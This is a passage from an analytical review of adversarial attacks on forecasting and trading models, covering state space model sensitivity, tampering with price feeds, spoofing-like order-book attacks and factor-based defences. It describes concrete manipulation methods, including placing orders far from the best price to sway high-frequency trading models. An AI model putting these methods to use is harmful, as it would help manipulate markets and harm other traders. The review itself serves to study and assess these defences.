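and an attacker who can change each reading by ε moves the forecast by 25ε. Another forecaster fits the best straight line to all 96 readings, which is a projection onto the two-dimensional surface of straight lines. An adaptive attacker can then move the forecast by only about 2ε. Both states have two dimensions, but the second forecaster is about twelve times as hard to attack. Projection helps here because 96 readings really do share two intrinsic features.

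Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analysed this sensitivity for SpaceTime, a recent model of this type. In a linear version, the forecasts are Hu, where u is the input window and H is a fixed matrix. The largest error that a change of length one can cause is the largest singular value of H, which is the most H can stretch any input. Their upper bound on the error grows with the dimension of the state, but in a simulation the error rose only from 4.04 with two dimensions to 4.10 with three and 4.11 with six. It grew much more clearly with the forecast horizon and window length, in models whose internal dynamics amplified or nearly amplified old disturbances.

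They also trained the full model on attacks that stop just before a detector raises an alarm. One detector was an autoencoder with a two-number code, and another measured recent forecast error. For comparison, they trained a third model on attacks with a fixed size limit. The models predicted one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead.

| Attacks used in training | Clean error | Error under attack | Length of attack | Error per unit of length |
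|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by the autoencoder | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634.5 | 0.35 |
| Limited by the forecast-error detector | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236.1 | 0.46 |
| Limited in size | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397.0 | 0.39 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 10% is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39, and it compares two kinds of adversarial training, not an adversarially trained model with an undefended one. The model trained against attacks limited by the autoencoder had the largest absolute error, because that detector let through much longer attacks. Dividing error by attack length corrects for this only if error grows in proportion to length.

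On three other datasets, Anand and Pappas do compare with an undefended model. Training cut the error under attack by 5% for traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for daily births. The river flow improvement came from better forecasting on clean data, where the error fell from 10.62 to 7.35. The error added by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75.

Their other attack uses no gradients. It multiplies the whole window by a constant chosen to stay below the alarm threshold. On the traffic data, it caused an error of 0.261, compared with 0.069 for projected gradient descent. However, projected gradient descent probably stopped too early, and the scaling attack needs the true future values, or a good guess, to choose the constant. The attack still exposes a limit of projection, because any linear filter that leaves a clean window unchanged also leaves a scaled copy unchanged. Scaled data can also be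 realistic, as when a household uses 20% more electricity every hour.

### Tampering with a price feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who alters price data in transit between a broker and an automated trader. Three neural networks predict whether a share's price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Each input contains the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the trading volume for each of 25 minutes. Software reduces these 125 numbers to 17 features, mostly recent returns, volatility and trends.

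An attacker cannot know future prices, so Nehemya and colleagues computed one fixed pattern of changes from 120 past windows and added it to windows from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or 3.6 cents for shares worth around $141. On clean data, the three networks were correct about two thirds of the time, and half of the test windows preceded a rise. With the pattern added, they predicted a rise for more than 92% of windows on average. Random changes of the same size shifted that share by no more than two percentage points. Patterns computed on one network worked almost as well on the others, probably because they all used the same features.

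Reducing 125 numbers to 17 did not prevent the attack, although nobody tested a model that takes the raw prices as input for comparison. The features also make the budget larger than it looks. A share with an annual volatility of 20% typically moves by about 0.14% in five minutes, so a 0.02% shift is a seventh of a normal move. Luszczynski's 2% budget is larger than a typical daily move, which was 1.6% for one of the shares in that study.

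A trader's software usually slides its window forward every minute, so successive windows overlap. For the fixed pattern to line up with every window, each minute's price would need up to 25 different false values. An attacker restricted to one false price per minute could line the pattern up with only one window in 25, and the others would contain parts of two copies. Nehemya and colleagues did not face this conflict because they drew their test windows separately.

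Defences did poorly even though the defenders knew the exact pattern and the attacker did not adapt. A nearest-neighbour detector failed to find the altered windows, and a neural network raised too many false alarms. Retraining on data that included 40% altered windows cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from nearly 70% to just under 60%. Nehemya and colleagues also suggest comparing prices from several brokers. This check does not depend on the geometry of the data, but it costs money and harmless timing differences can trigger it.

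### Attacking through real orders

If a model uses the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell, traders can influence it without breaking into any system. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested this on historical Nasdaq data. Their models combine the ten best prices on each side into one average, weighted by the number of shares offered at each price. Each model takes 6,000 of these averages, covering one minute, and predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over ten seconds.

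Suppose 1,000 shares are for sale at $9.02 and buyers want 1,000 at $9.00, so the weighted average price is $9.01. An offer to sell 100 more shares at $9.02 raises the average by 0.05 cents. The same offer at $9.11 raises it by 0.48 cents, ten times as much, for almost the same capital, and is less likely to find a buyer. In an example that Goldblum and colleagues plotted, the attack placed most of its orders far from the best price.

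The market limits these attacks in ways that an ε budget does not. The attacker can add only whole shares, each order stays in later snapshots until somebody trades at that price, and the average must stay within the range of listed prices. Goldblum and colleagues simulated these rules and capped the total value of the attacker's orders at $100,000.

| Share and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average value of orders | Share of all orders in the book |
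|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, neural network | 36.6% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric, neural network | 36.9% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia, neural network | 35.7% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |

*Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.*

Random orders worth more than $2 million cut the Ford network's accuracy by only 3.4 points. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. Adding even one share was therefore a relatively large change.

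The attacker lost less than $1 on average, before fees, because few of the orders led to a trade and prices rose about as often as they fell. A single attempt could lose more. These attacks used the whole minute of data, including orders that had not yet arrived when the attacker acted. A more realistic version fixes a sequence of orders in advance. When this version was computed on the Ford neural network and used against a different type of network, with orders amounting to 0.8% of the book, it produced the chosen wrong answer for 40% of the eligible windows that the second network had classified correctly.

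The sequences resemble spoofing, in which a trader fakes supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010, so the main risk to an attacker may be prosecution. The simulation also replays historical data, so no other trader reacts to the false orders. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated such reactions on a cryptocurrency exchange. They calculated that 31% of large orders over a few days in December 2024 could have spoofed the market, though this does not mean the traders intended to. They also found that models which ignore an order's distance from the best price describe the data poorly.

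An attacker can also move future traded prices by placing real orders, but has to buy or sell at worsening prices to do so, and none of these studies measures that cost. Orders can't change recorded prices, so Luszczynski's attack, which edits 300 days of price history, requires tampering with the data.

### Would common factors protect a trading model?

A model that reads only the factors shared by many assets should be hard for one trader to manipulate. Suppose it keeps k principal components of N standardised share returns, and an attacker changes the return of share j by δ. The squared length of the change that reaches the model is

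δ² · (Uⱼ₁² + … + Uⱼₖ²)

where Uⱼᵢ is the weight of share j in component i. Averaged over all shares, this is δ²·k/N. With the 16 factors found in the S&P 500, about 3.2% of the squared length survives, or 18% of the length. On average, the attacker therefore needs a change more than five times as large for the same effect on the factors. A share that dominates an industry factor would give the attacker more influence.

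This protection depends on the attacker controlling only a few shares. A dishonest broker can alter all 500 prices at once, and a small shift in the direction of the market factor passes through the projection unchanged. Placing orders in 500 order books would require about $12 million if every share needed as much as Ford did, though nobody has tested whether the attack scales this way.

Factors also leave out company-specific information, which a model needs to predict a single share's own movements, and there is little low-dimensional structure to replace it. If the model is equally sensitive in all directions, keeping the 38 components that a 95% threshold requires for 40 independent returns would mean that an attack had to be only about 3% larger to succeed. Repairing data by comparing it with the past, as in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, is also difficult because a window of returns rarely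 has a close match in the share's history.

None of these trading studies tests a factor-based defence against an adaptive attacker, and such a test may not exist, so the case for factors rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, finds no effective way to detect or defend against the stock-price and transaction attacks it compares.

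Price prediction models also have very little accuracy to lose to such a defence. Goldblum and colleagues' best model for Ford beat guessing by 3.2 percentage points. PCA lowered the smartphone activity classifier's accuracy by 2.3 points, and a similar drop here would remove most of the Ford model's advantage over guessing.
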